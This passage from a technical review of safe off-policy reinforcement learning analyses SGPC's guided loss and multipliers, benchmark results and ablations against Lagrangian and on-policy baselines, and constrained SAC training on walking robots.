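The last term pulls the actor towards the safer action with weight μ, the second multiplier. The stop-gradient operator sg makes the safer action a fixed target during differentiation. Without it, the two copies of a would cancel and the term would have no effect on the actor.

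TD3-SGPC extends the loss of TD3-Lag in the same way, so its guided loss is

J_guide = E[−Q_r1(s, a + Δa) + λQ_c(s, a + Δa) + μ‖sg(a + Δa) − a‖₁].

Both algorithms minimise

[ρJ_guide + (1 − ρ)J_orig]/(1 + λ), with ρ = 0.5.

They train the critics as before and update the two multipliers by

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(E[Q_c(s, a + Δa)] − d))

μ ← μ + η_μ E[‖Δa‖₁].

Since ‖Δa‖₁ is never negative, μ grows while the search finds improvements and otherwise stays constant. When λ falls from 3 to 1 after a violation, the cost term's weight relative to reward drops by two thirds, but the pull keeps its full weight. If the policy drifts back over the limit in step 4 of the cycle, the pull therefore returns at full strength.

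In the one-parameter example, this can end the oscillation. Suppose λ starts at 0, the cost starts at the limit, η = 1, and the reward doesn't level off. Without guidance, the cost exceeds the limit by 1 in every cycle. With a constant pull of 0.25 that acts only above the limit, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.75 in the first cycle and 0.25 in the second, then settles at the limit. This assumes an accurate critic with no lag.

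SGPC updates λ using the predicted cost of the modified action instead of the action the robot takes, so λ can fall while the actor is over the cost limit. With a limit of 2.5, for example, λ falls if the actor's actions have an average predicted cost of 2.7 and the modified actions average 2.4. SGPC then depends on μ to bring the actor back under the limit.

### Centring the critic on measured costs

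A biased critic would shift the point at which guidance begins. Liu and colleagues therefore compute

ĝ = (average predicted cost in the replay batch) − (average discounted cost measured in the current epoch)

and subtract ĝ from Q_c in the search. If the critic predicts 2.0 on average and the measured cost is 2.6, ĝ is −0.6, so the search adds 0.6 to every prediction. This can correct the kind of underestimation that Wu and colleagues measured in SAC-Lag, provided the error is about the same everywhere.

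Liu and colleagues call ĝ only a heuristic because of the mismatch in states and horizons described earlier. Even a perfect critic can produce a large ĝ. Suppose Ant needs 50 steps to reach running speed and incurs no cost until then. If the discounted cost from a mid-run state is 2.5, the discounted cost from the start of the episode is 0.99⁵⁰ × 2.5 ≈ 1.5. If the batch contains mostly mid-run states, ĝ is about 1.0, and guidance begins only at a predicted cost of 3.5. That corresponds to about 35 speeding steps per episode instead of 25.

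The correction also applies only to the search. The loss for λ and the cost terms in the actor's loss use the critic's original predictions.

### Results at three cost limits

Liu and colleagues compared SAC-SGPC and TD3-SGPC with the four OmniSafe baselines they had retrained and with CVPO, using five seeds on each of eight tasks. Each cell below gives the mean reward and mean test cost at a limit of 25 per episode.

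| Task | SAC-SGPC | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,886; 7.0 | 2,201; 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,658; 0.0 | 1,998; 15.6 |
| Hopper | 1,121; 4.0 | 827; 0.7 |
| Walker2d | 2,831; 1.5 | 2,851; 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 6,006; 0.0 | 5,926; 0.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.6; 12.6 | 23.3; 9.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.8; 13.0 | 29.5; 14.4 |
| PointButton1 | 29.4; 14.4 | 33.8; 8.8 |

All 16 SGPC mean costs are within the limit, whereas 13 of the 40 baseline means exceed it. The gains in reward are less consistent. SAC-SGPC earned about twice as much as SAC-Lag on Ant and three times as much on Walker2d, and its results varied far less. However, it earned less on HalfCheetah, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. TD3-SGPC earned less than TD3-Lag on every task except Walker2d, with the largest relative loss on Hopper (827 against 1,096). CVPO was the safest baseline, with a mean cost above the limit only on PointButton1, by 0.1.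 It also earned more than SAC-SGPC on Hopper and all three navigation tasks.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of 15 and 5 on four tasks:

| Task and limit | SAC-Lag | SAC-SGPC | TD3-Lag | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 15 | 964; 1.0 | 2,760; 0.1 | 1,525; 43.8 | 2,158; 11.8 |
| Ant, 5 | 1,953; 0.5 | 2,829; 0.6 | 1,267; 10.9 | 2,513; 1.0 |
| Hopper, 15 | 673; 22.6 | 1,138; 3.3 | 1,124; 7.3 | 1,071; 0.3 |
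| Hopper, 5 | 756; 32.7 | 1,046; 0.0 | 966; 390.2 | 1,059; 0.5 |
| Walker2d, 15 | 1,230; 23.4 | 2,790; 1.8 | 1,871; 17.6 | 2,764; 5.9 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 578; 10.4 | 2,601; 0.1 | 2,270; 7.5 | 2,718; 2.3 |
| PointGoal1, 15 | 17.5; 11.7 | 19.4; 4.1 | 23.9; 15.8 | 22.7; 6.3 |
| PointGoal1, 5 | 17.6; 5.1 | 18.7; 1.8 | 22.7; 4.1 | 22.1; 3.0 |

SGPC again met the limit in every case. The contrast was most striking on Hopper at a limit of 5, where TD3-Lag had a cost of 390 and TD3-SGPC had a cost of 0.5. TD3-Lag's cost on Hopper was 73 at a limit of 25 and 7 at a limit of 15, so it did not rise steadily as the limit fell. A lower limit should make λ rise faster, so it is unclear why the cost was so high at 5.

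### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations cover three tasks at a limit of 25:

| Version | Ant | Walker2d | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no guided loss | 1,331; 22.1 | 917; 26.4 | 20.5; 22.4 |
| SAC, guided loss only | 2,262; 1.5 | 2,869; 51.3 | 20.2; 13.0 |
| SAC, no pull | 1,580; 15.5 | 861; 14.0 | 20.5; 20.0 |
| SAC-SGPC | 2,886; 7.0 | 2,831; 1.5 | 25.6; 12.6 |
| TD3, no guided loss | 2,544; 20.3 | 2,655; 12.4 | 23.5; 24.1 |
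| TD3, guided loss only | 1,815; 50.6 | 2,749; 17.2 | 23.2; 11.7 |
| TD3, no pull | 903; 30.2 | 2,815; 27.6 | 23.3; 26.1 |
| TD3-SGPC | 2,201; 5.0 | 2,851; 11.7 | 23.3; 9.6 |

The versions without the guided loss score almost the same as SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, so they add little to the main comparison. The versions without the pull towards the safer action still evaluate the critics at safer actions, but their costs are higher than those of the full method on all three tasks. TD3 without the pull exceeded the limit every time, as expected if λ responds to safer actions than the robot takes. The pull therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

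The case for keeping the original loss is weaker. With the guided loss alone, SAC's cost on Walker2d was 51.3 with a standard deviation of 101.8, but a single bad policy out of five could produce both figures.

The reward gain on PointGoal1 also seems to depend on one run. SAC-Lag averaged 20.6 with a standard deviation of 10.3, which would fit four policies earning about 25 and one earning almost nothing. SAC-SGPC had no such failure at its default settings, but the same pattern appeared in four of the five other settings Liu and colleagues tried for the number and size of the random changes, and at cost limits of 15 and 5. SGPC still lowered the cost in all these cases, so its effect on safety is better supported than its effect on reward.

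The ablations don't test the central idea, that the second multiplier should keep its value after the policy meets the cost limit, because none of them removes the centring term or lets μ fall.

### Lasting caution

A multiplier that never falls could keep the policy too cautious. A large μ does no harm where the critic predicts a cost within the limit, because the pull there is zero. But SGPC applies the limit to every state separately, whereas the original constraint applies only to the average. Suppose the predicted cost is 4 in half the states and 1 in the other half. The average of 2.5 meets the limit, but SGPC still pulls on the actor in the higher-cost states whenever it finds a safer action. If it lowered the cost in those states to 2.5, the average would fall to 1.75, or about 17 speeding steps per episode instead of 25.

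As μ grows, the limit acts more like a hard ceiling in each state. On velocity tasks, μ's learning rate is ten times λ's, so this can happen early in training. The paper proves that the best policy for the original problem is also best under SGPC, but only if it already satisfies the added constraint. A policy that offsets high-cost states with low-cost ones may not satisfy it.

The results are consistent with the policies remaining somewhat cautious. Averaged over the eight tasks, SAC-SGPC used 26 per cent of the permitted cost and TD3-SGPC 33 per cent, and TD3-SGPC usually earned less reward than TD3-Lag. The experiments cannot show whether μ, the separate limit for each state or some other part of training is responsible.

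Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (*CSPO*, 2026) avoid this question with an extra penalty that disappears as soon as the estimated average cost meets the limit. They adjust its strength according to how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, so that a small change in the policy does not overshoot. They prove that the penalty leaves the possible solutions of the constrained problem unchanged. But their method is on-policy and measures the current cost with fresh data.

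### Errors in the guide

SGPC chooses its safer actions with the same cost critic that trains the actor. Suppose the critic correctly predicts a cost of 3.0 for the actor's action, but predicts 2.4 for a nearby action whose true cost is 3.6. The search selects the costlier action, and μ pulls the actor towards it. Subtracting ĝ cannot help because it shifts both predictions equally. Once the critic learns the true cost, the pull changes direction, but the increase in μ remains.

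Comparing more candidates makes such errors more likely to determine which one is selected. If the errors were independent, the lowest of 16 would average 1.8 standard deviations below zero, and the lowest of 64 about 2.3. Errors for neighbouring actions are usually similar, so the real effect should be smaller. The experiments show no consistent benefit or harm from a larger search. As the number of candidates increased from 16 to 1,024, TD3-SGPC's cost rose from 0.7 to 20.6 on Hopper but fell from 11.7 to 5.5 on Walker2d.

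### Comparison with other remedies

Liu and colleagues did not compare SGPC with CAL, ORAC or COX-Q. CAL is the most important omission, because its quadratic penalty also damps oscillation and its safety margin addresses the cost bias that SGPC's guidance depends on. Beating SAC-Lag and its PID version does not show that SGPC improves on these newer methods.

Another remedy provides some indirect evidence. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song et al., 2026) computes λ afresh from recent episodes instead of accumulating violations. If all episodes have the same cost c and the cost limit is d, its default settings give λ = 0.1(2c − d), clipped to between 0 and 10. The penalty therefore starts once the cost exceeds half the limit, and it follows the current cost immediately. The cost settles exactly at the limit only if the λ needed to keep it there is 0.1d.

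With five seeds and a cost limit of 25, their SAC version had a reward of 2,317 and a cost of 14.6 on Ant, 2,863 and 15.1 on HalfCheetah, 1,136 and 16.0 on Hopper, and 2,733 and 12.9 on Walker2d. SAC-SGPC had lower costs on all four tasks and higher rewards on Ant and Walker2d. The two papers' results come from separate experiments, so small differences may reflect their setups.

Yu and colleagues also measured oscillation during training, using the on-policy version of their method. On Ant, the cost crossed the limit from one update to the next 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lag. It was over the limit in 6.7 per cent of updates, compared with 38.7 per cent for PPO-Lag. Their λ changed more than ten times as much per update as PPO-Lag's, so a stable cost does not require a steady multiplier. Liu and colleagues support their claim of reduced oscillation with curves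 of test cost and do not count crossings.

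## Samples and violations compared with on-policy methods

On-policy methods avoid several of the problems described so far, such as old states in the batch and a gap between the exploring policy and the learned one. Off-policy methods accept these problems in return for needing fewer trials. Whether the exchange pays depends on what one counts:

- environment steps needed to reach a given reward
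- violations during training
- reward and cost of the finished policy
- computing time.

### How often each step gets used

An on-policy method that collects batches of 20,000 steps gets only 50 batches from a million-step run, and it discards each one after a few updates.

SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag typically draw 256 transitions from the replay buffer for each update. At one update per step, a stored transition enters 256 updates on average, and at 20 updates per step it enters 5,120. Early transitions are used most because they are available longest. At one update per step, if the buffer discards nothing, a transition stored 1 per cent of the way through the run enters about 1,200 updates, while one stored with 1 per cent of the run left enters two or three.

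### Results after equal numbers of steps

Liu and colleagues trained the on-policy methods CPO and CUP for as many steps as their off-policy methods. They used one million steps on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and three million on the other tasks. The table compares the results with those of the plain off-policy variants, listing mean reward and then mean test cost. Every method had a cost limit of 25 per episode and was run with five seeds.

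| Task | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331; 22.1 | 2,540; 20.0 | 2,369; 35.2 | 2,164; 51.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322; 195.3 | 2,186; 9.9 | 1,802; 30.4 | 1,727; 17.8 |
| Hopper | 932; 17.1 | 1,096; 72.9 | 1,105; 61.1 | 1,386; 10.9 |
| Walker2d | 921; 27.1 | 2,680; 14.1 | 1,520; 44.9 | 2,136; 119.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,974; 0.5 | 6,085; 28.6 | 5,393; 1.7 | 3,966; 13.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6; 21.3 | 23.5; 24.1 | 7.1; 19.4 | 9.9; 18.5 |
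| CarGoal1 | 34.8; 25.9 | 29.9; 27.3 | 12.1; 29.6 | 17.2; 11.9 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6; 26.9 | 34.7; 16.5 | 12.0; 31.1 | 6.9; 24.4 |

On the three navigation tasks, the plain variants earned 1.7 to 5 times as much reward as the on-policy methods. Their costs on PointGoal1 were only slightly higher.

The off-policy methods had no such general advantage on the velocity tasks. On Ant, SAC-Lag earned little more than half of CPO's reward, although CPO exceeded the cost limit. On Hopper, CUP had more reward and less cost than either plain variant. TD3-Lag compared better with the on-policy methods than SAC-Lag did. Over all eight tasks, TD3-Lag beat an on-policy method on both reward and cost in nine of 16 pairings and lost on both in two. SAC-Lag won on both in four pairings and lost on both in one. In the remaining pairings, one method had more reward and the other had less cost.

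SAC-Lag's average reward on Ant is probably low because some runs failed. The standard deviation is 1,789, which is consistent with three policies earning about 2,790 and two earning about −860, though other splits are possible. If so, the successful runs learned quickly enough, and the problem is unreliable training.

Replay did not make the final policies noticeably less safe in these results. The plain off-policy variants exceeded the limit in seven of 16 results, and the on-policy methods did so in eight, six of which were CPO's.

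Liu and colleagues caution that CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, and may need more steps to converge. The table therefore compares results at a given step, which may differ from the methods' eventual results.

### Longer on-policy runs

In an appendix to their paper on CAL, Wu and colleagues ran five on-policy methods for five million steps each to see where they would settle. These were CUP and four others:

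- PDO, which uses a Lagrange multiplier
- RCPO, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward
- IPO, which adds a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply near the limit
- CRPO, which switches between raising reward and reducing cost.

CAL reached a reward comparable to the best on-policy method's on each task, in far fewer steps. IPO earned more than CAL on several navigation tasks but was clearly worse on the speed-limited ones. None of the five on-policy methods met the limit on every task.

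IPO's navigation results illustrate how a slower method can end up ahead. Suppose an off-policy method approaches a reward of 20 and an on-policy method approaches 25, but the second learns six times as slowly. With exponential learning curves and time constants of 0.5 and 3 million steps, their rewards are:

| Steps | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 million | 20.0 | 15.8 |
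| 5 million | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 10 million | 20.0 | 24.1 |

The off-policy method would lead by more than two to one at one million steps, but the on-policy method would lead at ten million. Both comparisons would be correct, and which one is relevant depends on how many steps are practical. Someone training a physical robot may never reach five million steps, whereas someone with a fast simulator can run for longer.

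The ranking of methods by cost can also change during training. A robot that has not yet learned to run cannot break a speed limit, so a method that learns slowly may look safe at first, as the methods compared with COX-Q did on Humanoid.

### The claim of a thousandfold saving

The largest claimed advantage comes from the 2022 CVPO paper by Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed SGPC. They report up to 1,000 times better sample efficiency than on-policy methods, which is the most favourable case. They define sample efficiency as reaching the same reward with both the fewest samples and the lowest violation cost, so the figure need not be a ratio of steps alone.

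CVPO's advantage was less consistent in the equal-step experiments on SGPC. It scored 26.8 on PointGoal1, nearly four times as much as CPO, but scored lower than CPO on Ant (1,659 against 2,369) and Humanoid (3,006 against 5,393). CVPO stayed within the cost limit on both Ant and Humanoid, while CPO exceeded it on Ant. These results show that CVPO's advantage does not extend to every task, but they do not refute the original claim, because Liu and colleagues changed CVPO's update frequency to match their other methods and tested it on different versions of the tasks.

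### Gains from replay and gains from the repairs

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* compares COX-Q with CUP, RCPO and two on-policy methods with PID multipliers, using the settings that OmniSafe recommends for runs of one million steps. On the navigation tasks, the on-policy methods kept to the cost limit but earned much less reward than the off-policy methods, including those without COX-Q's changes. This suggests that off-policy learning itself raises reward per step.

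SAC and CPO differ in more than their use of old data, for instance in SAC's entropy bonus and CPO's trust region. A strict test of replay would train one algorithm with and without old data and keep everything else the same.

The repairs matter more on the velocity tasks, where SAC-SGPC beat CPO or CUP on both reward and cost in 14 of 16 pairings, while SAC-Lag did so in four. SAC-SGPC and SAC-Lag both learn from a replay buffer, so replay cannot explain the difference between them.

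Li, Kooij and Spaan found that COX-Q also learned much faster than the on-policy methods on the velocity tasks. Its critics probably contributed to this lead, since they account for most of its gain over other off-policy methods.

CAL outperforms the on-policy methods because it combines replay with a safety margin, a quadratic penalty and a high update-to-data ratio. Without the margin, the final policy violated the constraint on two tasks, so replay alone would not have made CAL satisfy its constraints as well as it does.

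### Violations during training

Training in fewer steps usually means fewer total violations, even if the robot commits more of them per step. Suppose an on-policy method averages 25 violations per episode, exactly the permitted limit, and needs five million steps, or 5,000 episodes. It accumulates 125,000 violations. An off-policy method that averages 60 per episode but needs one million steps, or 1,000 episodes, accumulates 60,000. Its total would be lower than the on-policy method's as long as it averaged fewer than 125 per episode.

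The comparison changes if only the excess over the limit counts, because the on-policy method then has none and the off-policy method has 35,000 in total. The total number of violations matters if each one damages the robot, but the excess may be the better measure if the limit marks how much wear the robot can tolerate in each episode.

There is less direct evidence on training violations than on reward. The comparison of SGPC with CPO and CUP includes only test costs. Wu and colleagues report that CAL matched the on-policy methods' performance with far fewer violations during training, but CAL is designed to be cautious, so this result does not apply to SAC-Lag.

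The driving tests with COX-Q do include a plain variant, SAC-Lag, which was also safer per step than PPO with a PID multiplier. Over the same 512,000 steps, PPO had 2.4 to 2.8 times as many unsafe events, in one training run per method.

### A constrained SAC on a physical robot

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a version of SAC-Lag on Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kilograms and has eight motors. The constraint limits how far the body tilts. At each step, the safety signal is

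min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|),

and its expected value has to be at least zero. Pitch is the forward or backward tilt and roll the sideways tilt. A robot with a pitch of 10° and a roll of 12° has a signal of 5°, while a pitch of 20° lowers the signal to −5° or less.

A second critic predicts the future safety signal for the actor, and the multiplier responds to the average signal in a replay batch. Nine states with a signal of 5° and one with −40° average 0.5°, so a policy can satisfy the learned constraint and still fall occasionally. Old states in the batch also delay the multiplier's response.

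The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about an hour and a half, with roughly 60,000 steps for each direction. At 50 steps per second, that is 40 minutes of movement. Much of the remaining time probably went on standing up, since each reset took more than 12 seconds. An earlier study needed two hours and 160,000 steps to train one walking policy on the same type of robot. Ha and colleagues attribute the improvement to updating the networks after every step instead of between episodes, not to the constraint.

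Two of the three training runs on flat ground needed no help from a person, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. When the robot fell, a hand-designed controller stood it up again, and a scheduler chose the walking direction that would take it back towards the middle of the training area. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices, and needed 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the smaller training areas.

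In simulations with five seeds, constrained SAC fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 times for SAC without a safety term. A fixed penalty weight of 1 led to fewer falls than the learned multiplier, but a weight of 100 was too high and lowered the reward. The simulations also included TD3 and the on-policy PPO, and constrained SAC was among the methods that needed the least data.

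The multiplier's advantage is therefore that it doesn't require a search for the right weight. On a physical robot, a search that included a weight of zero could cause more than 100 falls in the zero-weight run alone, while the multiplier's single run causes about 40. Someone who already knows a good weight, perhaps from a similar robot, would do better to keep it fixed.

The study shows that constrained off-policy learning can work on hardware in a practical amount of time. It doesn't show that the constraint prevented falls on the physical robot, because Ha and colleagues did not train an unconstrained version there. They also did not train PPO on the hardware, so the comparison with on-policy learning comes from simulation. A heavier robot, or one that cannot stand up by itself, might not survive 40 falls.

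### Exchanging computation for steps

With a higher update-to-data ratio, an agent learns more from each step but needs more computation. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, without a cost constraint. They updated the critics 20 times per step, whereas Ha and colleagues made two updates per step. The A1 learned to walk in about 20,000 steps, or 20 minutes, on flat ground and on four other surfaces, including grass and a hiking trail.

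The two studies illustrate the trade-off between robot steps and critic updates, although their robots and tasks differ. The A1 took a third as many steps as Minitaur needed for one direction, but its critics received 400,000 updates compared with Minitaur's 120,000.

In simulation, Smith and colleagues could vary the number of updates per step on its own. Plain SAC learned faster with 20 updates per step than with one, and needed roughly 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. Methods that keep the critics from overfitting their current targets needed fewer steps. REDQ, which takes the lowest estimate from a random subset of critics, needed about 5,000 fewer. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did better still and requires less computation.

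If the computer trains while the robot moves, the total time is approximately

steps × max(time per step, updates per step × time per update).

The A1 robot acts every 0.05 seconds, so 20 updates per step require 400 updates per second. Smith and colleagues' final program ran 2,400 per second, so the robot's own speed was the bottleneck. A PyTorch version supported only 7.5 steps per second. At that rate, 20,000 steps would take 44 minutes instead of 17, and the robot would react less often.

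Constrained methods require extra computation. CAL's ensemble and SGPC's search for safer actions both need additional evaluations of cost critics, and Wu and colleagues describe CVPO as slow because it samples many actions.

Wu and colleagues also found that raising the update-to-data ratio for other off-policy methods did not necessarily make the policy safer. One plausible reason is that repeated training fits the cost critic more closely to targets that may already be too low. Remedies designed for reward need care when applied to cost. REDQ's minimum over critics, like that of twin critics, would make the underestimation of cost worse. Layer normalisation is not designed to push estimates up or down, so it looks like a safer choice for cost critics, though Smith and colleagues did not test it on them.

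Whether the exchange saves time depends on how fast steps arrive. Suppose an on-policy method needs five million steps and an off-policy method needs 500,000, with 20 updates per step at 2,400 updates per second. Leaving out the on-policy method's own training time, the totals are:

| | Robot, 20 steps per second | Simulator, 10,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 69 hours | 8 minutes |
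| Off-policy | 7 hours | 69 minutes |

Compared with the on-policy method, the off-policy method saves more than two and a half days on the robot but takes about eight times as long in the simulator. Training time is a poor guide to the number of steps, and Smith and colleagues cite a real example. Another group trained a simulated ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, in 20 minutes by running many simulations in parallel. The A1 needed the same time on real ground, but the simulated robots took 14.7 million steps, more than 700 times as many.
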